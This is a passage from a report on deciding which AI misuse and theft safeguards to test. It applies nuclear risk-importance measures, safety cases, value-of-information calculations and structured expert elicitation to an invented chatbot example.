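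Safeguards therefore need to be tested together, though not in every combination. A provider with ten safeguards could attack the full system once, then repeat the attack ten times with a different safeguard switched off each time. Those 11 tests would directly measure each safeguard's risk achievement worth, whereas testing every combination would take 1,023 tests.

### How US nuclear plants vary the assurance

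American nuclear regulation shows how a ranking like this can determine the amount of checking. Older rules divided a plant's equipment into "safety-related" and everything else, and safety-related equipment needed what the NRC calls special treatment. NRC's *Guidelines for Categorizing Structures, Systems, and Components in Nuclear Power Plants* defines this as requirements that provide more assurance than normal industrial practice. Since 2004, a rule known as 10 CFR 50.69 has let operators sort equipment by its actual importance to safety as well. The text in eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* sets out four categories:

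| Category | Status under older rules | Importance to safety | Assurance the operator must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-related | Significant | Special treatment, plus monitoring that performance matches the risk model |
| 2 | Not safety-related | Significant | Monitoring that performance matches the risk model |
| 3 | Safety-related | Low | Reasonable confidence from periodic inspection and testing, without much of the special treatment |
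| 4 | Not safety-related | Low | No specific testing duty under this rule |

The operator starts with a risk model of its own plant, and other specialists must review the model. A panel then assigns the categories. It must include people who know risk analysis, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The panel must consider accidents the model leaves out, preserve defence in depth and categorise whole systems rather than single parts. Before relaxing the treatment of category 3 equipment, the operator must show that any increase in the risk of core damage would be small, taking common-cause failures into account.

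The operator reviews its experience at least once every two refuelling outages and updates the model and categories where needed. If tests show that category 3 equipment is failing about as often as the analysis assumed, or more often, and the analysis no longer holds, the operator must adjust the equipment's category or treatment. NRC (2021) instructs inspectors to check that operators use their performance data in this way.

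Two features of this system would suit AI. Category 2 covers equipment that safety depends on but earlier rules overlooked. The AI equivalent might be a limit on how fast data can leave a company's network, if no regulation mentions it and it is the main obstacle to stealing a model. Category 3 allows lighter checks on less important equipment but still requires some. But AI lacks the starting point for this approach, a reviewed risk model of each system built on years of operating records.

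Nuclear engineers don't rely on importance measures alone. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000) that engineers usually score items one at a time, although a group of items may matter even when no single item in it does. In the theft model from the invented example, suppose that two-person approval and the limit on data transfers would each be enough to hold a thief's chance of success at 20%. Removing either one leaves the expected loss at 50 units, so each has a risk achievement worth of 1, and an institute that scored them separately would conclude that neither mattered. But if removing both made every attempt succeed, the loss would rise to 250 units.

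The advisers also called the cut-off values somewhat arbitrary. Some plants rated an item as highly significant if its risk achievement worth was above 2 and its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.005. Other plants used different numbers, and nobody knew how these choices affected the risk of core damage. The result also depends on which harms the assessor counts. Refusal training scores 2.5 when the institute counts only misuse. If the institute adds the 50 units from theft to both the top and bottom of the ratio, the score becomes (70 + 50) ÷ (28 + 50), or about 1.5, which is below the cut-off of 2. The committee advised giving the expert panel results from alternative methods and varied assumptions, so that its members could see how easily each item's category might change.

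### Finding the claims that carry the argument

Importance measures need a numerical model, but some reasons for thinking a system is safe are hard to express as probabilities. A safety case can include these reasons alongside numerical ones. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer starts with an objective, breaks it into claims that would together establish it, and keeps breaking those claims down until evidence can support each one directly. Reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

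Suppose the objective for the invented chatbot is no more than 50 successful misuses a year. The case would then include these claims:

- Users make no more than 1,000 serious attempts a year.
- Refusal training, the classifier and account screening stop 60%, 90% and 30% of the attempts that reach them.
- The classifier runs on every route into the model.
- The classifier's 90% holds for attempts that have already got past the refusals.

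A reviewer can suppose that each claim in turn is false and check whether the objective is still met. It is met without account screening, when there are 40 misuses. It is not met without refusal training (70) or the classifier (280), or if the classifier stops only half of the attempts that get past the refusals (140). The whole argument depends on the last two claims in the list, which are easy to miss in a table of percentages. Under a stricter limit of 30 misuses, the case would need account screening too.

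Buhl and colleagues say one benefit of safety cases is that an explicit argument makes it easier to see how overall safety changes when a safeguard stops working. They acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases make systems safer, although most practitioners consider them effective.

Safety engineers have criticised how AI researchers use the method. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe a published example that links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. A reviewer can't test an assumption that the developer never wrote down, so a case like this hides the claims the institute most needs to find. Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a developer writes the case after finishing the system to justify a decision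 it has already made. They want developers to base the case on a risk assessment that begins early in development and continues after release.

### Are the probabilities too uncertain?

Nuclear engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, but an AI safeguard's failure rate depends on who is attacking it and can change when somebody finds a new method of attack. The strongest classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment let through 3% of requests under one kind of attack and 19% under another, which would lower its maximum risk achievement worth from 33 to about 5. A critic could reasonably object that a ranking built on such figures is only guesswork that looks precise.

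One response is to give up single figures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a method in which assessors use defined bands. The institute can then check whether the order of the safeguards stays the same across the whole of each band. Here is the invented example again, with independent failures, if the share of attempts that each safeguard lets through could be half or double the estimate:

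| Safeguard | Share let through | Range | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10% | 5–20% | 5–20 |
| Refusal training | 40% | 20–80% | 1.25–5 |
| Account screening | 70% | 35–100% | 1–2.9 |

The classifier ranks first or ties for first wherever the true values lie, even though its own score could vary fourfold. The number of attempts makes no difference, because assuming 100 or 10,000 a year instead of 1,000 changes both sides of each ratio by the same factor. This helps because the number of serious attackers is one of the hardest things to estimate.

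But how often employees attempt theft does matter when the institute compares safeguards against different harms. Losing the classifier would add 252 units of loss a year, and losing all the protection against theft would add 200. If the true rate of attempts is between half and twice the rate assumed in the model, the second figure could be anywhere from 100 to 400, so the institute can't tell which loss would be larger.

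Dependence between safeguards is a more serious problem, because a wide range for each safeguard's individual rate doesn't account for it. Refusal training fell from second place to third when the classifier did worse against attempts that had got past refusal training, although neither safeguard's separate test results had changed. The institute should therefore vary how much the safeguards' failures overlap, as well as their individual rates. The classifier stays first in the cases worked through here, which is enough to justify examining it before the other two. The institute would need new measurements to settle the order of refusal training and account screening.

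## When is a test worth its cost?

A test helps a decision only if at least one possible result would change what somebody does. The classifier came first in every ranking of the invented chatbot's safeguards, but that alone doesn't mean the institute should pay to test it. If the provider will leave the classifier unchanged whatever the result, even a perfectly accurate test prevents no harm.

The value of information is how much learning something before a decision is expected to improve that decision. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a machine-learning model used to find flaws in X-ray images of welds. Di Francesco and colleagues note that even an unreliable model poses no risk beyond its development costs if nobody uses its output. Similarly, a test result has no value beyond satisfying curiosity if nobody will act on it.

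### Perfect information

Suppose the institute's specialists believe there is an 80% chance that the classifier stops 90% of the attempts that reach it, which leaves 28 misuses a year, and a 20% chance that it stops only 50%, which leaves 140. These probabilities, held before a test, are called priors, and the next section covers how good experts are at supplying them. The provider could strengthen the classifier, which would be certain to limit misuses to 28 a year but would add a loss equivalent to 40 units, in money and in harmless requests wrongly blocked.

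| Choice | Loss if the classifier is strong (80%) | Loss if it is weak (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | 28 | 140 | 50.4 |
| Strengthen it | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Learn which it is, then choose | 28 | 68 | 36 |

Without a test, the provider should keep the classifier, because 50.4 is less than 68. If it could learn the truth first, it would strengthen only a weak classifier, and the expected loss would fall to 36. The difference is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

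EVPI = expected loss of the best choice now − expected loss when choosing after learning the truth

Here the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is 50.4 − 36 = 14.4 units. No test can be worth more than this, so the institute can reject any test that costs more than 14.4 units without working out how accurate it is. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, likewise uses EVPI as an upper bound on what a company should spend on trying out an AI system.

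### An imperfect test

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose this test flags 80% of weak classifiers but also 10% of strong ones, and the provider strengthens the classifier only if the test flags it.

| Classifier | Result | Probability | Provider's choice | Loss | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | No alarm | 0.72 | Keep | 28 | 20.16 |
| Strong | Alarm | 0.08 | Strengthen | 68 | 5.44 |
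| Weak | Alarm | 0.16 | Strengthen | 68 | 10.88 |
| Weak | No alarm | 0.04 | Keep | 140 | 5.60 |

The last column adds up to 42.08, so the test is worth 50.4 − 42.08 = 8.32 units. Statisticians call this the expected value of sample information (EVSI):

EVSI = expected loss of the best choice now − average expected loss of the best choice after each possible result

The test is worth 6.08 units less than perfect information. False alarms account for 3.2 of these units, because the provider spends 40 units unnecessarily 8% of the time, and missed weak classifiers account for the other 2.88. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) recommends a study if its expected value of sample information (EVSI) is greater than its cost. If this test costs 5 units, its EVSI of 8.32 exceeds its cost by 3.32.

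To compare the result with a budget in pounds, the institute must set a price for a unit of loss. Jackson and colleagues note that the body that assesses treatments for the UK's health service pays around £20,000 to £30,000 for a year of healthy life. If the institute would pay £10,000 to prevent one unit of loss, it should pay at most £83,200 for the test.

Strengthening the classifier costs 40 units, and a weak classifier lets through 112 more misuses than a strong one, so strengthening is worthwhile if the probability that the classifier is weak exceeds 36% (40 ÷ 112). The test is useful because an alarm raises that probability from 20% to 67%. If the specialists had initially put it at 5%, an alarm would raise it only to about 30%. The provider would then be right to treat the alarm as probably false and leave the classifier as it is, so the test would be worth nothing.

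A test's value also depends on which decision it is for. One of Srivastava's invented cases is an AI agent that issues refunds without human approval. In a shadow run, the agent processes real requests but its decisions have no effect. The run can show how often the agent makes mistakes, which matters for deciding whether to trust it with money. Srivastava gives the run zero information value for a decision that depends on how much money the agent would save, because it provides no evidence about savings.

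### Accepting and dropping by the same formula

The provider's access logs cost 2 units a year, and the specialists think there is a 95% chance that they avert 10 units of theft. The expected benefit is 9.5 units, so keeping the logs is clearly right. A perfect test would change that decision only in the 5% of cases where the logs avert nothing, and would then save the 2 units they cost. The test is therefore worth 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units, and the institute should accept the logs without testing whether they work unless the test is almost free.

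The warning text costs 3 units, mainly because it makes the chatbot refuse some harmless questions. It has a 5% chance of averting 10 units of harm. Its expected benefit of 0.5 units is less than its cost, so the provider should drop it. Perfect information would reverse this decision 5% of the time, gaining 10 − 3 = 7 units when it did, so the information is worth 0.35 units.

The institute uses one calculation to decide whether to test, accept or drop a safeguard. It accepts or drops the safeguard when it is already so confident in that choice that a test would rarely change it, and it tests when a wrong choice is fairly likely and would have serious consequences.

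The most uncertain measure is not always the one most worth testing. A monthly security reminder to staff might cost 0.1 units and have a 50% chance of averting 10 units of harm. Nobody knows whether it works, but perfect information is worth only 0.05 units, half as much as for the logs, so the provider should send the reminder without testing it.

### The cost of waiting

These figures assume that the result arrives at once. Suppose the classifier test takes three months and the provider does not change the classifier in the meantime. A weak classifier then lets through 35 misuses before anyone strengthens it, and the value of the test over the year falls from 8.32 units to 3.84, which is less than its cost of 5. If the test took six months, even an alarm would not justify spending 40 units to strengthen the classifier for the rest of the year, so the test would be worth nothing. The loss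 from waiting would be smaller if the institute counted several years of benefit from the stronger classifier.

Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues (2022), in *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty*, included this cost of delay when they compared two hypothetical tests for toxic chemicals. The fast test cost $5,000, took a year, and narrowed a chemical's toxicity to a 10,000-fold range. The slow one cost $5 million, took five years, and narrowed it to a 100-fold range. In one scenario, the fast test would have been worth $9.8 billion and the slow one $11.3 billion if results were instant. Because people remained exposed while the regulator waited, the delay reduced these values to $7 billion and minus $2.3 billion. The regulator would therefore have done better to act on what it already knew than to wait for the slow test.

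A quick test is poor value if its results are too vague to act on. In another scenario, the regulator knew more at the start but could act only once it was fairly sure whether the risk was above or below a limit. The fast test settled this in 9% of cases and was worth $168 million, while the slow test settled it in 53% and was worth $1.4 billion.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used the method to compare a five-day animal study with the traditional two-year one. EPA's *Value of Information (VOI) Case Study on ETAP* reports that the short study was the better choice in most scenarios. The agency's outside reviewers, the EPA Board of Scientific Counselors, found the calculations sound but warned that the result depended on the assumptions (*Responses to Charge Questions*, 2024). They said nobody should take it as support for abolishing the longer assessment in other contexts.

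### Spending a fixed budget

An institute with a fixed budget can't run every test that is worth more than it costs. It has to ask how much value each test gives for the money. Suppose it can choose among these five, with invented figures for the two new ones:

| Safeguard to test | Value of the test | Cost of the test | Value per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for researchers | 4 | 2 | 2 |
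| Searches of usage records | 5.4 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Classifier | 8.32 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Warning text | 0.35 at most | 1 | 0.35 at most |
| Access logs | 0.1 at most | 1 | 0.1 at most |

With 5 units to spend, the institute should test the identity checks and the searches, which together are worth 9.4, rather than the classifier. With 7 units, it should test the identity checks and the classifier, which together are worth 12.32. If it chose tests by working down the last column, it would spend 5 of the 7 units on the first two and have too little left for the classifier. Comparing whole sets of tests is therefore safer when there are few enough to list.

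The values of separate tests can be added together only if the result of one doesn't affect the need for another. In the theft model, two-person approval and a limit on data transfers were each enough to keep a thief's chance of success low. An institute that has confirmed that one of them works has much less reason to test the other, so it should run the tests one at a time rather than commit to both.

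Reusing a test's result can completely change the order. Health economists multiply the value of information for one patient by the number of patients whose treatment depends on the answer. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money*, an analysis of supervised HIV treatment in sub-Saharan Africa, used an effective population of 1.6 million. If 20 companies use the same classifier and face the same choice, a test worth 8.32 units to each company is worth 166.4 units in total. No single company would pay 30 units for it, but a public institute could reasonably do so and publish the result.

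The same reasoning applies to safeguards that aren't worth testing separately at each provider. Perfect information about access logs is worth 0.1 units to one provider and 20 units to 200 providers combined. A single well-designed study of whether logs deter theft might therefore be worthwhile, even though each provider is right to accept its own logs on judgement. However, the findings apply to every provider only if they are alike in the ways that affect the result. If the classifier's performance depends on who attacks it, testing it on a homework helper may reveal little about how well it would protect a tool for chemists.

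### Cheaper tests

Automation has made some attacks very cheap. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a system that generates attacks on AI agents. Its successful attacks cost an average of no more than $0.10 each to generate. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an automated tool for breaking into computer networks. The tool outperformed nine of ten professionals in a live trial and cost about $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a human tester.

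A test costs more than the attacks themselves, because someone must also check the successes and work out what they imply about real attackers. Tests of agents on long tasks remain expensive. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight standard sets of tasks at roughly $800. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that overall testing costs were rising even as the price of running a model fell, and that these costs were putting testing out of reach for independent and academic groups.

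Researchers have found several ways to make testing cheaper. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts how an agent's run will end and stops it early. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) chooses each question based on the earlier answers, which cuts the cost of an evaluation by about 98%. But preparing this second method costs as much as 68 full evaluations, so it saves money only after about 70 uses. A laboratory that tests every version of its model will reach that number quickly, but an institute that tests a product once won't save money unless it shares the preparation with others.

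When tests become cheaper, some safeguards that were better accepted on expert judgement become worth testing. If automation cuts the cost of testing the warning text from 1 unit to 0.1, a reasonably accurate test becomes worthwhile, since perfect information is worth 0.35. The institute could send the chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests with the warning and 1,000 without it, and compare the answers. It can't test the access logs this way, because automated prompts can't measure deterrence. An institute that chooses tests because their costs have fallen, without considering what the information is worth, could end up testing chatbots thoroughly and security and governance hardly at all.

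A cheap test can also show whether an expensive one is needed. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest this approach for the evaluations that European Union law requires of the most advanced models. To find out whether a model can discover and exploit software flaws, an evaluator could start with a test that points it to the faulty code. A model that clearly fails even then is unlikely to succeed in the real world, so the evaluator can stop. If it succeeds, the evaluator moves on to harder and more realistic tests. With safeguards, the evaluator can stop if the cheap test reveals a weakness, because there is no need to pay an expert to attack a classifier that simple attacks already defeat.

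Suppose a quick test catches half of weak classifiers and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the probability that the classifier is weak falls from 20% to 11%. Assuming the full test detects the remaining weak classifiers as well as before, it would then be worth only 2.8 units, less than the 5 units it costs, so the institute should skip it. Mougan and colleagues do not offer such a formula for real evaluations. They call weighing an evaluation's information against its burden an open challenge.

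### Checking what is already known

Before paying for a test, the institute should find out whether someone has already run it. One way to check is with an evidence gap map, a grid with a row for each measure and a column for each outcome. Each cell lists the studies of that measure's effect on that outcome, usually with a rating of how reliable they are. Organisations in global health and development use these maps to decide which research to fund.

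For AI safeguards, the rows could be the 831 mitigations that Saeri and colleagues collected, once someone had merged the duplicates. The columns are harder to choose, because researchers would have to agree on which outcomes matter. Three sensible outcomes are attacks blocked in a laboratory, harmless requests refused, and misuse by real users. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment with seven layered safeguards would fill cells in the first two columns but not the third.

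An empty cell is not in itself a reason to run a test. Even if the cell for the warning text is empty, for example, it may not be worth filling. But a filled cell can save the institute a good deal of money. If existing studies of similar classifiers lowered the probability of a weak one from 20% to 5%, the full test would lose all its value, and an afternoon's reading would save 5 units. If the studies raised the probability to 35%, the test's value would more than double, to 17.6 units.

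### Can the numbers bear the weight?

The 20% chance that the classifier is weak is the specialists' informed guess, made without data, and the value of the test depends on it. But the institute only needs to know whether the test is worth 5 units, and it is for any prior between about 15% and 62%. Below that range, the provider should keep the classifier without running this test, and above it, strengthen the classifier without running it. Two specialists who say 20% and 50% can order the test without resolving their disagreement. If they say 5% and 30%, they at least know that they are arguing about whether the probability is above or below 15%. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) develops the mathematics for assessors who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one.

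Di Francesco and colleagues used break-even points of this kind for their welds. They compared sending every image to a human inspector with a hybrid method, in which the inspector sees only the images where the model reports a more serious flaw. The hybrid method was better when more than 82.4% of welds were sound if all the flaws were small gas pores, or more than 87.2% if they were all cracks. An engineer who was confident that at least 90% of welds were sound could choose the hybrid method in either case without counting the flaws first.

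Perfect information is worth most when the institute is undecided between keeping a safeguard and dropping it, which happens at a prior of 20% for the logs and 30% for the warning text. Even then, it is worth only 1.6 units for the logs and 2.1 for the warning text. If the estimates of the safeguard's cost and possible benefit are right, a test that costs more than this is not worth running for a single provider, whatever the prior.

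Like the expected-loss model, the calculation leaves out possibilities nobody has imagined. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that the classifier stops nothing, perhaps because a new product bypasses it, and the chance that it is strong falls to 78%. The value of perfect information then rises from 14.4 to 18.6 units, so an institute that left out this possibility would undervalue the test by almost a quarter. Institutes therefore have good reason to keep part of the budget for open-ended attacks that aren't chosen by calculation.

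A rough range of weights is often enough to decide whether to run a test, which also helps answer the objection that some harms can't sensibly be weighed against others. Few people would agree on how many wrongly refused homework questions equal one successful request for a weapon design. But the classifier test has some value if a misuse counts for anything between about half a unit and seven units. Above seven, the provider should strengthen the classifier even after a good result, because the 5% chance that the test has missed a weak classifier is too dangerous. The lack of an agreed weight may therefore not matter much for the gravest harms, since every plausible weight leads to more protection. However, the method uses averages, so it doesn't account for who suffers the harm or whether anyone can reverse it. People who care about those things have to add them as separate limits.

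Incentives are a harder problem. A provider who doesn't want the classifier tested can make the test appear not to be worth its cost just by putting the chance of weakness at 10% instead of 20%. The provider can also exaggerate the burden. Mougan and colleagues say that regulators weighing an evaluation's burden may consider how far the provider's constraints are self-inflicted.

In *Value of information case study*, Simon, Ryman and Becker soon applied the EPA's method to a default exposure limit that regulators can assign to a chemical without new toxicity tests. They concluded that their analysis strongly supports using the default. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, collaborated on the work. Its involvement doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and a quick default may well protect people better than a long wait for test results. But the industry gains from a result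 that reduces testing, so outsiders need to be able to check the inputs.

The EPA's reviewers asked the agency to publish its precise inputs so that others could repeat the calculation, and to vary the cost and duration of testing to see whether the answer changed. An AI institute could require the same of providers, or set the priors itself.

Srivastava proposes a stricter rule for expanding an AI system's use when company policy requires a numerical check of the risk. The company credits a safeguard only with the effect shown in live tests, taken at the lower end of the margin of error. If that evidence is missing, the company extends the trial instead of expanding use. Under this rule, a company gains nothing by guessing confidently, but it must also run tests that the value-of-information calculation would reject. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that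 overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no benefit. The institute could reasonably apply the strict rule to the classifier, whose failure would raise misuse tenfold, and accept the provider's access logs on expert judgement.

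## How good is expert judgement about which safeguards work?

The institute's choice to test the classifier and accept the access logs depended on two estimates from its specialists: a 20% chance that the classifier is weak and a 95% chance that the logs avert 10 units of theft. If specialists often get such estimates wrong, the institute will choose the wrong tests. The reliability of their estimates depends largely on how they are asked for them and on whether they learn of their mistakes in the course of their work.

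### Surveys of AI experts

The simplest way to gather expert judgement is to send many people the same questions and count the answers. A survey is quick and prevents any one adviser's opinion from dominating, but it can't make up for inviting the wrong people or asking the wrong question.

Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 specialists what companies should do when trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. The 51 who replied rated up to 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Risk assessment before deployment and tests for dangerous capabilities rated highest, and both averaged 1.9. Even the lowest-rated practice, notifying other laboratories before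 deploying a powerful model, averaged 0.4.

The answers date from April and May 2023, so they are mainly of historical interest. Even then, they would have been little help in choosing what to test, because respondents agreed with almost every statement. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, or about 15 seconds per statement. Schuett and colleagues suspect the statements' abstract wording raised agreement. For example, two people can agree that companies should screen their customers while having quite different checks in mind.

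The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked two evaluators to assess the survey, and both rated it highly (Pacchiardi and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). But *Evaluation 1* (The Unjournal, 2025) warned that the survey probably over-represented safety-minded people and that it is hard to tell what agreement in the abstract implies for real-world implementation. Schuett and colleagues had acknowledged that their invitation list probably favoured people they knew. A forum post, *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, questioned how the results supported their conclusion that companies need to improve their risk management, and called for a follow-up survey with more careful sampling and question design.

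Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked a question closer to the institute's. They approached 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The 76 who completed the survey said how far they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce each of four kinds of risk. This table gives the results for five of the measures:

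| Measure | Experts who agreed it would be effective (range across the four risks) |
|---|---|
| Sharing reports of incidents and security threats | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62–87% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

This survey is also dated, since GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were among the leading models at the time. Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, and another 29 people started the survey without finishing it. When Uuk and colleagues chose the 27 measures, they considered whether each had a plausible link to lower risk and whether experts had recommended it before. Such a list probably contains few measures that experts would call useless, so the survey does little to help an institute decide what to drop.

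Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This assumption may have favoured the top three measures, because incident reports, audits and risk assessments reduce harm only if somebody, such as a regulator, acts on them, while a filter blocks a dangerous request with or without a competent regulator. They acknowledge that, as a result, the survey may overestimate the practical impact of some measures.

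The share of experts who think a measure works is a poor guide to how well they think it works. Suppose all the experts believe that safeguard A cuts a risk by 2%. Half believe that safeguard B cuts it by 60%, and the other half believe that B does nothing. A survey that asks only whether each safeguard works would give A 100% and B 50%, although the average estimate for B is a 30% reduction, 15 times the estimate for A. B is also much more likely to be worth testing, because the experts disagree about its effect by enough to change a decision.

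In 2025, a later survey by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked about research instead of existing safeguards. In *Expert Survey*, 53 specialists each rated some of 105 research areas on importance and tractability (how readily work would make progress). Six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned evaluating dangerous capabilities. Protecting model weights and controlling access to systems rated high on importance but low on tractability. A funder could use these results to choose research projects, but an institute can't use them as evidence that a company's existing safeguard works. For example, a specialist may think that research on weight security is hard and still believe that an ordinary rule requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights prevents most theft.

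### Asking for numbers

The institute needs estimates such as "the classifier stops 90% of the attempts that reach it", each with a range. Procedures for getting these estimates usually start by asking each expert privately, because people who hear a senior colleague's view first tend to move towards it. The Delphi method, which the MIT panel used to rank risks, limits this influence by using anonymous rounds, but a panel can converge without becoming more accurate. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which estimated outcomes for women with a childbirth injury, argues that committees and Delphi panels force agreement and so hide real uncertainty.

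The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a version of Delphi that does not seek agreement. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to run it for clinical trials of rare diseases. The organisers recruit 10 to 20 experts and send them the existing evidence. Each expert answers the questions alone, and then the group sees everyone's answers without names. A facilitator asks why the answers differ and keeps dominant members from taking over. The experts then answer again in private, and an analyst combines these second answers mathematically.

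Jiang and colleagues advise phrasing questions in terms that match the experts' daily work, such as how many of 20 patients would recover. The equivalent for the classifier would be "Of 100 serious attempts that get past the refusals, how many would also get past the classifier?" Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible numbers, a level of confidence that the truth lies between those two numbers, and a best estimate.

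Suppose one specialist gives a range of 5 to 30 with a best estimate of 10, and is 60% confident in the range. Colleagues may have chosen other confidence levels, so the analyst converts all the ranges to 80% to compare them. One simple way is to multiply the distance from the best estimate to each end by 80 ÷ 60. The lower end becomes 10 − 5 × 1.33, or about 3, and the upper end becomes 10 + 20 × 1.33, or about 37. Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when they are asked directly for an 80% range.

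*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested the procedure on questions about the Great Barrier Reef, such as how many starfish divers would count or how warm the water would get. Its 76 participants, randomly divided into eight groups, estimated 14 quantities, 13 of which could later be checked against real measurements. The groups' combined estimates were almost always more accurate than those of individuals. Discussion improved the estimates further, partly by exposing misunderstandings. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per tow of a diver and cut this to 0.6 during the discussion, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

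The experiment also casts doubt on the usual ways of choosing experts. Hemming and colleagues cite earlier studies in which years of experience, self-ratings and colleagues' recommendations did not predict accuracy in many fields. Jiang and colleagues also report that publication records and experience were poor predictors. Yet Schuett and colleagues chose people partly by their publications and positions, as most AI surveys probably must. These criteria help to find people who know the subject, but the best-known person may not give the most accurate numbers, so a varied group is usually a safer choice than one eminent adviser.

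Averaging experts' estimates reduces error because individual errors partly cancel out. If ten specialists each misjudge the classifier by about 15 percentage points in random directions, their average will typically be off by about 5 points (15 ÷ √10). But if all ten rely on the same benchmark, and it overstates the classifier's performance by 15 points, their average will overstate it by 15 points too. The discussion in IDEA can reveal the shared source if somebody mentions it, but it can't supply evidence that nobody in the group has.

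The reef was also a favourable subject for forecasting because scientists had monitored many of these quantities for years and no adversary was trying to make the forecasts wrong. Jiang and colleagues warn that where data are scarce, nobody can check the accuracy of the estimates until a trial is under way. For a treatment that no clinician has used, they recommend starting the analysis from a prior that assumes almost nothing about its effect. Similarly, for a new safeguard, an institute could ask specialists how often attacks succeed without it, which they may know, and rely on a test to measure its efficacy.

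### Weighting experts by their accuracy

Cooke's classical model is a method for estimating which experts deserve the most trust on a subject. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer calibration questions, also called seed questions, whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers score these answers and give the better-scoring experts more weight on the questions that nobody can check (*Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*). Researchers who used the method to predict British food prices after Brexit wrote their calibration questions about past price changes (*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices*).

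The model scores experts on statistical accuracy and informativeness, the terms used in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which examined a World Health Organization (WHO) study of foodborne disease. An expert is statistically accurate if the truth falls inside her ranges about as often as she claims. Suppose her 90% ranges contain the true answer to only five of ten calibration questions. If each range really had a 90% chance of containing the answer, she would do that badly only about once in 600 attempts, so she gets a very low score. The informativeness score is higher for narrower ranges, because otherwise an expert could score well by saying that a classifier stops between 0% and 100% of attacks.

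The weights can change what the institute does. Suppose two specialists put the chance of a weak classifier at 5% and 30%, and the institute is considering the imperfect test that costs 5 units:

| Weight on the specialist who said 5% | Combined chance that the classifier is weak | Value of the test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 23.75% | 10.6 | Test |
| 50% | 17.5% | 6.8 | Test |
| 75% | 11.25% | 2.9 | Don't test |

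Some evidence supports performance weights. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* describes a check on 62 past studies. Researchers set the weights using some of each study's calibration questions, then scored the weighted and equally weighted panels on the rest. The commentary presents the results as clear support for performance weights, but it was written to defend a forecast of sea-level rise that had used them. The check could also cover only questions with known answers.

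The difficulty with AI safeguards is writing good calibration questions. Jiang and colleagues rejected Cooke's model for rare diseases because so few quantities are known. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal question as one whose answer is unknown when the experts respond but available later. An AI institute could ask what share of a fixed set of attacks will succeed against a product in next month's test, or ask about the unpublished results of a test it has already run. Either question would show which experts understand how filters behave under attack, but not who can best judge how many real attackers would give up, which no test next month will measure.

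### When experience produces skill

Specialists often judge a safeguard quickly from experience, without building a model or giving a range. Gary Klein spent much of his career studying professionals with good intuition, such as fire commanders, while Daniel Kahneman documented the errors of people who trusted their intuition too much. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuitive judgements should be trusted only when the environment is regular enough for cues to predict outcomes reliably and the person has had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback.

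Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some recognised dangerous infections before blood tests detected them, though at first they couldn't explain how. They had seen many sick babies and soon found out which ones were infected. People who make long-term forecasts of political events meet neither condition. Experienced analysts did no better than people who simply read newspapers.

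Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often had a feeling that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected the ones he had singled out. His predictions kept coming true, and he presumably became more confident in them.

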